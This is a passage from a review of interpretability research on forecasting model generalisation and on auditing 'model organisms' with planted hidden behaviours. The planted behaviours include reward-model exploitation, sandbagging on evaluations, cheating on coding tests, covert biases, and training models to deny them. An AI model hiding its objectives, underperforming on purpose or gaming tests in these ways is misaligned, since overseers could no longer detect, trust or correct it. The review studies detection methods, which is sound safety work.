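Eighteen models followed neither rule. They labelled a new string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets only half of the false ones right and would be 75 per cent accurate overall, while these models scored at least 99 per cent.

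Li and colleagues suspect that the cause is a vestigial circuit, which the model needed early in training but no longer needs. Checking the first symbol is a useful shortcut before a model has learned to count. Later, the model may learn to suppress the shortcut on familiar strings but not on new kinds of strings. All 18 models had one layer and had trained without weight decay, which may remove such circuits. The 60 one-layer models trained with weight decay all ended up counting. Many one-layer models that eventually learned to count also seemed to pass through a stage at which they judged new strings by the first symbol.

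This evidence fits the explanation well, but Li and colleagues did not isolate the circuit. If they are right, a mechanism with no visible effect on any familiar input can determine what a network does on a new one. Their forecast would not have revealed such a mechanism. It correctly implied that one-layer models, which have no hierarchical heads, would not nest, but it could not distinguish the 18 from the models that counted.

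### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Most of the hierarchical heads were of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the whole string has more closing brackets than opening ones, and to the other symbols if not. In "())(()", a violation-detecting head would attend to the third symbol and a sign-matching head to the other five. Sign-matching heads were much more common.

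To test whether the heads apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less closely on new strings, as expected if those heads helped to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. Models with sign-matching heads are thus more likely to nest, even though the heads themselves interfere with nesting. The results were similar when they ablated one head at a time or replaced each attention pattern with its average.

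The way Li and colleagues sorted the heads makes this less paradoxical. The opposite effects appeared when they sorted the heads by what they did on the new strings. When they sorted them by what they did on familiar strings, which is what the forecast uses, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on new ones. The heads used for the forecast and the heads that obstruct the rule therefore overlap only partly.

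Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning to nest. They compare this to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's response to painkillers. Hair colour can help predict the response, even though dyeing the hair would not change it. Similarly, an explanation that fails a faithfulness test can still support a correct forecast. But the forecast depends on the correlation holding, and a different training method could produce the heads without the nesting rule.

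The effects of ablation on familiar inputs also poorly predicted its effects on new ones. Flattening all the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but considerably changed many models' answers on new strings. The two effects had a correlation of 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the loss on familiar strings but fail on others. If so, self-repair can hide the parts of a network that matter most when its inputs change.

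### The same test on English questions

The second experiment trained 79 models, each with six layers and about 19 million weights, to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause. In the training data these were always the same word. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does".

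Li and colleagues looked for heads in the first three layers that, on familiar sentences, gave more than a fifth of their attention to the main auxiliary just before the model began its question. Fifty-nine of the 79 models had such a head. The published precision and recall imply that about 45 of these 59 mostly moved the right verb on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 models without the head. The difference is real but weaker than the one for brackets. All 79 models had the same architecture and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so their training settings could not have predicted which ones would move the right verb.

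Ablating these heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so they neither helped nor hindered the rule measurably. The obstructive heads in the bracket models are therefore not a general pattern.

### Predicting errors from the variables a model uses

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly conflicting conclusion in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They predicted whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly when the form of the prompt changed. The best predictors were the parts of its activations that causally affected its answers.

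On the IOI task, for example, the model works out whether the recipient's name came first or second and then produces the name in that position. Huang and colleagues located the directions in the running sum that carry this position. To forecast the model's behaviour on a new prompt, they copied the new prompt's value along those directions into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. If the answers changed as this two-step algorithm implies, they predicted that the model would also answer the new prompt correctly.

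Replacing American names with Chinese ones reduced the model's accuracy from 98 to 83 per cent. On the changed inputs, the causal method distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with at most 0.77 for the model's confidence in its own output. The causal method did best on eight of the ten changes tested.

The causal method's advantage over confidence measures was greatest when the new inputs reduced the model's accuracy most. In another task, the model named a city's country after seeing two examples. When both examples were cities in Vietnam, accuracy stayed at 89 per cent, and the causal method and the best confidence measure both scored 0.93. When both were in Suriname, accuracy dropped to 72 per cent. The causal method still scored 0.93, but the best confidence measure scored only 0.74. On a task with longer passages, however, confidence did better,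 scoring 0.93 against the causal method's 0.86.

The two papers' findings can both be true because the papers make different comparisons. Huang and colleagues compared signals within one model and found that the signals the model uses are more reliable than those it doesn't. Li and colleagues compared many models and found that a trait can reveal which rule a model follows without implementing that rule.

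The two methods also use different information. Li and colleagues complete their forecast before running the model on any new strings, whereas Huang and colleagues must run the model on each new prompt and use its answer. This makes the second method closer to checking an answer than to forecasting it. It could flag errors as they happen, but it cannot list failures in advance.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) traces how features influence each other during a reasoning step and trains a classifier to recognise faulty steps from the structure of the resulting graph. The classifier predicted errors well, but the structures that indicated errors were highly specific to the kind of problem. A classifier trained on one kind of problem may therefore be unreliable on another.

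### Arithmetic in digits and in words

*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study of larger models. It tested 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on the same 2,000 additions and subtractions, written in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Median accuracy was 87 per cent with digits and much lower with words.

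The researchers wanted to know whether a model fails on words because it does not use the neurons with which it solves problems in digits. To find these neurons, they compared each problem with a copy in which plus and minus had changed places, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. They measured how strongly the model preferred its answer to the first problem over its answer to the second, on a scale where the preference is 1 for the original prompt and 0 for the altered one. Each neuron's score is approximately

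score = (a₁ − a₀) × g

where a₁ and a₀ are its activations on the original and the altered prompt, and g is the rate at which the preference changes with the neuron's activation. The calculation uses the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it also works in languages where the model usually fails.

The top 1 per cent of neurons by average score on digits form the model's numeric circuit. Overlap is the number of neurons in both this set and the top 1 per cent for another format, divided by the number in either. The average overlap for English was 0.145, so about a quarter of the neurons in each set were also in the other. Two random sets would have shared about 1 per cent of their neurons.

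The loading for a single problem is the sum of the scores of the neurons in the numeric circuit, so a loading of 0.4 means that these neurons account for roughly 40 per cent of the switch between the two answers. The last two rows of the table cover Llama-3.1-8B only.

| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 36.4% | 17.9% | 6.8% |
| Average overlap with the numeric circuit | 0.145 | 0.078 | 0.069 |
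| Correlation between overlap and accuracy, across models | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Typical correlation between loading and a correct answer, across problems | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Variation in correctness explained by loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Variation in correctness explained by entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Models with more overlap were better at arithmetic in words, although the correlation for Italian was not statistically significant. Thirteen models is a very small sample, so even for English the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.9. Four of the models are from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family, so they are not independent. The comparison also does not control for size. If larger models have more overlap and are better at arithmetic in words, the number of weights might predict accuracy just as well.

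The results for individual problems are more convincing because they compare problems within one model. Loading was higher on correctly solved problems in nearly every model and language. De Varda and colleagues confirmed this by patching the circuit's activations from the original prompt into the altered one. The more the patch restored the original preference, the more likely the model was to have solved the problem. Patching random neurons gave a much weaker correlation.

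The circuit has to come from problems the model can solve. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit based on correctly solved digit problems had a correlation of 0.38 with correctness in English, compared with −0.05 for one based on wrongly solved problems.

### Failure is easier to predict than success

The models almost always got the answer wrong when the loading was low. When it was high, they were right more often, but the result was harder to predict. This makes sense if the numeric circuit is necessary but not sufficient for a correct answer, since a model might add correctly and still misread a number word beforehand or fail to produce the answer properly afterwards.

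Part of this asymmetry comes from how often the models fail. At the median accuracy for Italian, someone who always predicted failure would be right on 93 per cent of problems without looking inside the model. English is a better test because accuracy was higher, and low loading still meant almost certain failure.

De Varda and colleagues compared loading with simpler predictors in Llama-3.1-8B. Two of these were probes, small classifiers that they trained to predict from the model's activations whether its answer would be correct. Loading did at least as well as both probes in all three languages, and it required no labelled examples. But the probes were trained only on problems written in digits. Probes trained on those written in words might have done better, though they would have required labelled answers in each language.

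The strongest competing predictor was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens just before it answers. Entropy explained slightly more of the variation than loading in English, nearly four times as much in Spanish and almost twice as much in Italian. Anyone who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate entropy without finding a circuit. Loading still added a modest amount of information beyond the other predictors in every language.

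### Consistent circuits and consistent performance

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes a related measure called circuit stability. A model that has learned a general method should use much the same circuit on every version of a task, whereas a model that needs a new method for each version will eventually meet one it cannot handle. For each version, Sun uses an efficient approximation to estimate how much ablating each connection would harm the output, then ranks the connections by this harm. Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between the rankings for different versions.

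Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, using 64 versions of the task, one for each combination of number lengths from one to eight digits. The profiles fell into about five groups, and problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. This distinction would be unnecessary if the model treated a + b and b + a as the same problem. Consistent with this, swapping the lengths of the two numbers sometimes changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

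But using the same circuit on new inputs is not always desirable. Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights, evaluated logical expressions such as "not (True)". In expressions that contained only "not", adding brackets never changed the correct answer, yet the model used a different circuit and its accuracy fell by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contained "and", brackets could change the correct answer. The model again used a different circuit, but its accuracy held up. To predict accuracy from a change of circuit, a forecaster therefore has to know beforehand when the circuit should change.

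Sun also extracted the circuits from the same versions of the task on which accuracy was measured, so the results describe where a model generalises more than they forecast it. Within a group of similar circuits, a curve predicted almost perfectly how accuracy declined as the numbers grew longer, but it had three adjustable constants and was fitted to only about eight points. In a last experiment, written reasoning steps increased both stability and accuracy in two models with 8 and 9 billion weights. The experiment covered only one task, judging statements about sport, and Sun divided the statements at random, so it did not test a new kind of input. Sun describes the range of tasks and models as fairly limited.

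### Ranking image classifiers before they meet new images

A study of image classifiers comes closer to a true forecast. Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, trained 48 classifiers on three styles of picture and predicted how well they would do on a fourth, such as sketches. They extracted a circuit for each class of object in each training style. A model's score is

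average similarity of circuits for the same class − average similarity of circuits for different classes

The score is high if the model uses similar circuits to recognise dogs in photographs and in paintings, but a different circuit to recognise horses. It had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the unseen style. Accuracy on new pictures in the familiar styles, which is much easier to measure, had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the unseen style. The score was also the better predictor on two larger datasets, so this is one of the clearest cases where studying circuits improves predictions.

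However, Banerjee and colleagues did not test a forecast based only on how the classifiers were built and trained. The 48 classifiers combined four architectures, four training objectives and three forms of regularisation, and their scores clustered by training objective, so a forecast from these settings alone might have done very well, as it did for the bracket models. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given enough styles of picture, the ranking by score converges to the ranking by accuracy. But the proof assumes that a more accurate model always has a higher average score. This is the link in question, so the evidence for it comes from the experiments, not the proof.

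Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, found that the overall shape of an image classifier's activations on familiar objects forecasts poor performance on new kinds of image, so forecasts for image models may not need circuits. They compare measures of this shape to medical biomarkers, which can warn of a disease without revealing how it works.

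### Whether the link holds in larger models

None of these studies tests whether internal structure predicts behaviour on new inputs as well in large models as in small ones. Li and colleagues expect their approach to become harder as models grow, because training runs will vary less at random and each head will matter less. Their design also requires many comparable models, and nobody is likely to train 270 copies of a model with tens of billions of weights. Forecasters would therefore have to learn the link between structure and behaviour from small models and hope that it holds in a large one. Huang and colleagues tested new kinds of prompt only on a model with 8 billion weights. They did not run the causal method on a model with 70 billion weights, even on familiar prompts, because it required too much computation.

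De Varda and colleagues cover the widest range of sizes. Their correlation across 13 models shows whether models with more overlap are more accurate, but not whether overlap becomes a better or worse predictor as models grow. The correlation between loading and correct answers in English varied widely between models, from 0.11 to 0.56, but they do not report whether it changed with size.

A better test would derive a rule from the small models, use it to predict which problems a much larger model will fail, and only then check the larger model's answers. It would need a task that is still hard for the larger model in one form and easy in another. De Varda and colleagues suggest programming, where models write better code in common languages such as Python than in rarer ones such as OCaml.

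## Tests on models with a planted, known behaviour

In the forecasts described so far, researchers mostly knew in advance what a model might do. Someone auditing a new model does not, and if the audit finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether it missed something. Researchers can therefore test auditing tools on models with a behaviour they planted themselves. One team trains a model to do something unusual, often only in certain situations, and not to admit it. Testers who do not know what the behaviour is then look for it. A model made for this purpose is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. Because the first team knows what the behaviour is, it can measure a tool's uplift by comparing how often testers find the behaviour with and without the tool.

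The format goes back to an auditing game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward model, a second network that scores responses during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of testers found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. SAEs can therefore lead people to a planted objective, but because the game involved several techniques, it could not measure how much the SAEs added.

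A later game used models trained to do badly on purpose in tests of their abilities. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods, which included both black-box and white-box methods, reliably identified these models.

More recent studies use AI agents as testers, because human testers cannot repeat a game once they know the answer. These studies also plant behaviours in dozens or hundreds of models instead of a handful, which gives a larger sample.

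### When asking the model is enough

Suppose a tester uses an SAE to discover that a model flatters its users. If the tester would have learned the same thing by asking the model, the SAE looks useful but has added nothing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

They also prove a limit on what internal access can add. Imagine a tester who has seen some of a model's answers, has read its explanation of them (if it gave one), and must now predict its answer to a new question. With a tool's output as well, the best achievable accuracy rises by at most

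√(I/2)

where I is the average amount of information that the tool's output gives about the new answer, beyond what the tester could already work out. If the output only repeats what the model has explained, I is zero and the tool cannot help.

The limit is loose when I is above zero. A gain of five percentage points requires an I of only 0.005, which is less than 1 per cent of the information in a coin toss (0.69 on the same scale). The theorem is therefore a reason to control what testers can learn by asking, but it does not predict how much a real tool will help. It also applies to ideal testers, who can ignore useless output, while real testers may do worse with a tool than without it.

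To control what testers could learn by asking the models, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. Each copy gives yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request breaks a policy. Every input lists ten facts, such as a car's price, colour and condition. A randomly chosen decision tree determines the right answer from one to four of these facts. With two facts, the rule might be to buy new cars under $30,000 and used cars under $10,000. A third of the models also learned to give the true reason for each decision, another third learned to give a false reason that mentioned only facts the tree doesn't use, and the rest had no training in giving reasons.

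The testers saw a model's answers to ten random inputs and had to predict its answers to 90 others. One language model used the ten answers and the output of a single tool to write a rule in words, and another applied that rule to the new inputs. Only the tool's output differed between methods.

Two of the tools use gradients, which measure how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if the vectors representing a fact changed slightly. Relevance patching modifies this calculation. The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into token scores, as if they were the final activations. Circuit tracing builds a graph of how features influence each other. The table shows the testers' average accuracy in per cent.

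| What testers had besides the ten answers | Models giving no reasons | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

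Questioning the models worked better than any internal tool when the models' stated reasons were true. When the reasons were missing or false, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points, while SAEs, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable gain.

Even the gain from gradients may be partly due to how the testers used the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that had no access to the model's internals. It generated decision trees that fitted the ten answers and took a majority vote among them. Its accuracy was 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5 per cent in the three groups, about the same as with plain gradients and at most about three points below relevance patching. Real auditors would not be told that the rule was a decision tree, as the program effectively was, but the result suggests that the language models did not use all the information in the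 ten answers.

Accuracy understates how well gradients identified the relevant facts. Zhong and colleagues also scored the testers' rules with F1, which is high only if a rule names most of the facts that matter and few that don't. For models that gave no reasons, relevance patching raised F1 from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. With four-fact rules, it raised F1 from 34.0 to 56.7 per cent, but accuracy only from 57.2 to 60.8 per cent. A four-fact tree contains 15 tests, and a tester who knows that price matters still may not know the cut-off price. An auditor who could choose the inputs might find the cut-off by varying the price, but Pando's testers had to work with random inputs.

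### What the tools measured

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to five of the facts in 80 of the car models. They calculated how much of the variation in a tool's scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used that fact.

| Tool | Variation explained by which fact it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
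|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradients | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| SAE features, ranked by how distinctive they are | 33% | 0.2% |
| SAE features, ranked by gradients | 0.5% | 0.1% |

For example, the logit lens might give the brand a high score in every car model, whether or not the brand affects the decision. It shows what the input is about, but the tester needs to know what decides the answer. Hu and colleagues' distinction between information that is present in a network and information the network uses therefore matters in practice, and in these tests the right answer is known.

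Ranking SAE features by gradients removed the bias towards particular facts but did not reveal which facts the rule used, possibly because the SAEs were trained before the rules were planted and so may have no features for them. Another possible reason is that some SAE features reflect little of what a model has learned.

Zhong and colleagues had an AI agent try to improve the testers, and it ran 78 experiments over about 25 hours. The best version was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching, and dozens of attempts with SAE features, attention weights and other signals did not help. This makes it less likely that the tools failed only because of how the researchers presented their outputs.

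### Fourteen behaviours in a model with 70 billion weights

AuditBench is closer to a real audit, because its testers can talk to the model freely and do not know what kind of behaviour to expect. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, the model may subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

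The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method. These combinations gave 56 models.

The tester was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

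With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools were all black-box, and raised this to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. They use another language model to write many varied prompts. The five internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds a direction to the activations to push the model towards, for example, honesty. The table shows how much the five tools changed the success rate on average, in percentage points.

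| How the behaviour was planted | Weaker training against admitting it | Stronger training against admitting it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | +6.7 (from 40.2% to 46.9%) | −3.5 |
| Conversations demonstrating it | +0.9 (from 33.5% to 34.4%) | −3.8 |

The four changes average almost exactly zero. Much of the harm came from honesty steering, which lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed these false leads. The other four internal tools raised success by about three points on average, far less than the best black-box tools did.

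Internal tools did make a large difference in some cases. When scepticism towards regulating AI was planted with documents and the weaker training, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles. With two of the black-box tools, however, the agent succeeded in 15 runs. None of the internal tools helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff, while one black-box tool revealed this in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two models.

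A tool can provide evidence and still have a low success rate. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only to the known tests. SAEs produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have connected these features to the cheating. AuditBench therefore measures how useful a tool is to one particular agent, and its results could change as agents improve.

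Internal tools have done better on simpler secrets. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested models that conceal a piece of information. The oracles did better than the other interpretability methods on all three tasks and matched or beat the best black-box method on two.

### Traces left by narrow training

AuditBench models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on conversations. One reason may be that the training itself leaves traces in a model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces in 33 model organisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues ran random web text through each model before and after its extra training, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. Although the text was unrelated to the planted behaviour, adding a scaled-up version of this difference to the model's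 activations made its answers resemble the training material. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, for instance, a model trained on false facts about baking gave something like a cake recipe.

An agent that could see these results identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. An agent that could only chat did so for 39 per cent, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. The first agent was less successful at finding the details, scoring at least four out of five for only 30 per cent of the models.

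Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. When they removed this constant signal, the models did worse on the training documents, but two of the three did better on ordinary text. Adding unrelated text to the training data mostly removed the signal, and ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The 91 per cent may therefore reflect how easy it is to detect narrow training more than how easy it is to detect a behaviour.

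Szablewski and colleagues tested this concern by planting the same behaviour in several ways. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about 1 billion weights. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, because a behaviour that appears more often is easier to find by any method.

The quirk was still much easier to find in some models than in others. Testers using activation oracles found it in 41.1 per cent of attempts on models trained on it directly, but in only 16.3 per cent on models that had learned it from another model's answers. Quirks added as part of a more normal training process were also among the hardest to find. Otherwise, the planting method that made a quirk easiest to find depended on the quirk, the tool and the original model. Repeating the training with the data in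 a different order made little difference to the results, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect in this study, contrary to what Minder and colleagues found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. It is unclear why the results disagree, but they show that more varied training data does not automatically make a model a more realistic test.

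The best results in Szablewski and colleagues' tests generally required comparison with the original model, which outside auditors often do not have. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) states that many other detectors require the auditor to know what to look for, and often to have labelled examples of it. Its proposed method avoids this but still needs a clean model for comparison.

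### Damage from planting a behaviour

Planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 of the Pando models that had not been trained to give reasons. On average, these models kept 86 per cent of the original model's score for chat quality but only 47 per cent of its score for natural reasoning, which measures how hard it is to distinguish a model's written reasoning from the original's.

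Wang and colleagues then planted the same 80 rules using preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another, instead of training the models to imitate the right answer as before. The new models recovered much of the lost quality. The logit lens tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most, and changes in the quality scores explained about a quarter of the variation in that improvement.

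Similarly, in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues' study, the logit lens revealed a model's quirk more clearly the more general knowledge the model had kept (correlation 0.76). The logit lens may therefore have failed in Pando partly because the models there were damaged.

In a third group of models, the link between quality and ease of detection was less consistent. Wang and colleagues planted one of three biases in versions of a medical question-answering model with 8 billion weights: favouring a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent audited 163 versions that reliably showed one of these biases. Among versions with the racial bias, better medical accuracy went with more relevant internal readouts (a correlation of 0.49), but among those with the gender bias, better chat quality went with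 fewer relevant readouts (−0.40).

How much internal tools helped also depended on the bias. All three tools tested helped find the racial bias, but steering made the age bias harder to find. Success without internal tools correlated strongly (0.79) with whether the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. This is the elicitation confounder again, in models that nobody had trained to explain themselves. All these results are correlations, so they do not establish that repairing a model makes a tool work better.

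### How to weigh a success or a failure

A tool's success at finding a planted behaviour is weak evidence that it would find one that arose during normal training, because narrow training can make the planted one unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether the uplift measured on planted behaviours carries over to natural ones.

Failure is usually more informative than success. Zhong and colleagues argue that if a tool cannot find a simple rule about clearly named facts in a small model, it is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is reasonable, and the poor results for SAEs support it because they come from several settings. SAEs gave no reliable gain in Pando, little benefit overall in AuditBench and little usable signal in Szablewski and colleagues' models. But the argument assumes that the artificial case is easier in every respect.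 If training has damaged the model or a weak agent overlooks good evidence, a tool could fail the test and still be useful elsewhere.

It also assumes that the behaviour is really there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, screened 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven clearly showed their planted behaviour. An auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been largely right. (Sheshadri and colleagues did confirm that all 56 of the larger models showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model.)

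Kane and colleagues tested a different kind of audit on the seven models. They trained part of each model on examples related to its planted behaviour and measured how readily the model learned them. When they trained 10 to 20 per cent of the adjustable weights, the seven models learned the examples more readily than the unmodified model did. The method doesn't require a prompt that triggers the behaviour, but the auditor must already suspect what the behaviour is. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

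### Tests at more than one model size

Most of these studies do not test whether internal tools become more or less useful as models grow. Pando used one model with 2 billion weights, and Szablewski and colleagues used two of about the same size. Sheshadri and colleagues released 14-billion-weight versions of the AuditBench models but audited only the 70-billion-weight ones. Comparing Pando with AuditBench would not isolate the effect of size, because the behaviours, testers and tools also differ.

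Minder and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. After they accounted for the type of planted behaviour and the agent's access, most differences between the models were too small to distinguish from zero. So the traces of narrow training were still readable at 32 billion weights. However, only one of their seven models had more than 9 billion weights, and they planted different behaviours in different models, so they could have missed a moderate effect of size.

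Size has its clearest effect on a method that relies on the model's description of itself. Shenoy and colleagues train an introspection adapter, a small set of additional weights that makes a model report behaviours it has learned. They train one adapter on hundreds of models with known planted behaviours, then attach it to new models. When a behaviour was not in the adapter's training data, Qwen3 models reported it 37.7 per cent of the time at 0.6 billion weights and 77.3 per cent at 14 billion. The types of training data were the same at each size. Without the adapter, the figure was below 10 per cent at every size.

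On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the adapter, compared with 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best tool that reads internals. These results predate a correction to AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the training data for the stronger method of teaching models not to admit their planted behaviour, retrained the affected models and repeated the audits. The best black-box tool now has a success rate of 58.0 per cent, so it is uncertain how much of the adapter's lead remains.

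The adapter's reports can also omit the reason behind a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues applied it to a reconstruction of the original auditing game's model, which had learned 52 ways to exploit the reward model. The adapter's reports covered 16 of them but never the objective they served. The adapter's improvement with model size therefore suggests that larger models can be trained to report more of what they do, but not that their circuits or features become easier to interpret. Testing that would require planting the same behaviours, at the same strength, in several sizes of one model family and measuring how much internal tools help at each size.

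## Tests on unplanted behaviour and on deployed systems

When a model behaves oddly in a way that nobody deliberately trained into it, the true cause is unknown, so researchers can't check an explanation against it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues test explanations through predictions. If an explanation correctly names part of a prompt as the cause of a behaviour, it should help someone predict what happens when that part changes. The researchers can then change the prompt and check the prediction.

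### Odd answers in real conversations

They built an automated system that ran a model on 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The system sampled 30 responses to each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 searched them for unexpected behaviour that occurred at least 30 per cent of the time. An agent then investigated each case by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, sampling 30 responses to each edited version and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

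In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds the result down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 responses contained this kind of error. When the agent changed only the parameter names, to a and b, 1 of 30 responses contained the error. The names "upper" and "lower" also led to the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" mostly prevented it. Gemma apparently relied more on what the names suggested than on the arithmetic.

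The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discarded everything in between. Renaming the parameters, for example, reduced the error rate from 87 to 3 per cent, so that claim is true. The gap between the thresholds makes mislabelling by chance less likely. If a behaviour occurs half the time, two samples of 30 responses typically differ by about 13 points even when the edit does nothing. Each false claim comes from a hypothesis that the agent considered worth testing, so it is not obviously false.

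Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not repeat. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No gain from reading activations

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, as in AuditBench; a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in free text; or an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a description of each.

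The researchers repeated the test on Gemma with predictors from two other companies. The table shows each predictor's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| The conversation and an activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| The conversation and an NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
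| The conversation and an SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools also did not help Opus make predictions about Qwen3-8B or about a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Changing the number of tool calls or tokens per call made no clear difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, but it found none.

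When given the tools' output, Opus changed its verdict on 8 to 16 per cent of claims, mostly to predicting that the edit would have no effect. With the NLA, its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true claims and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Concepts without causes

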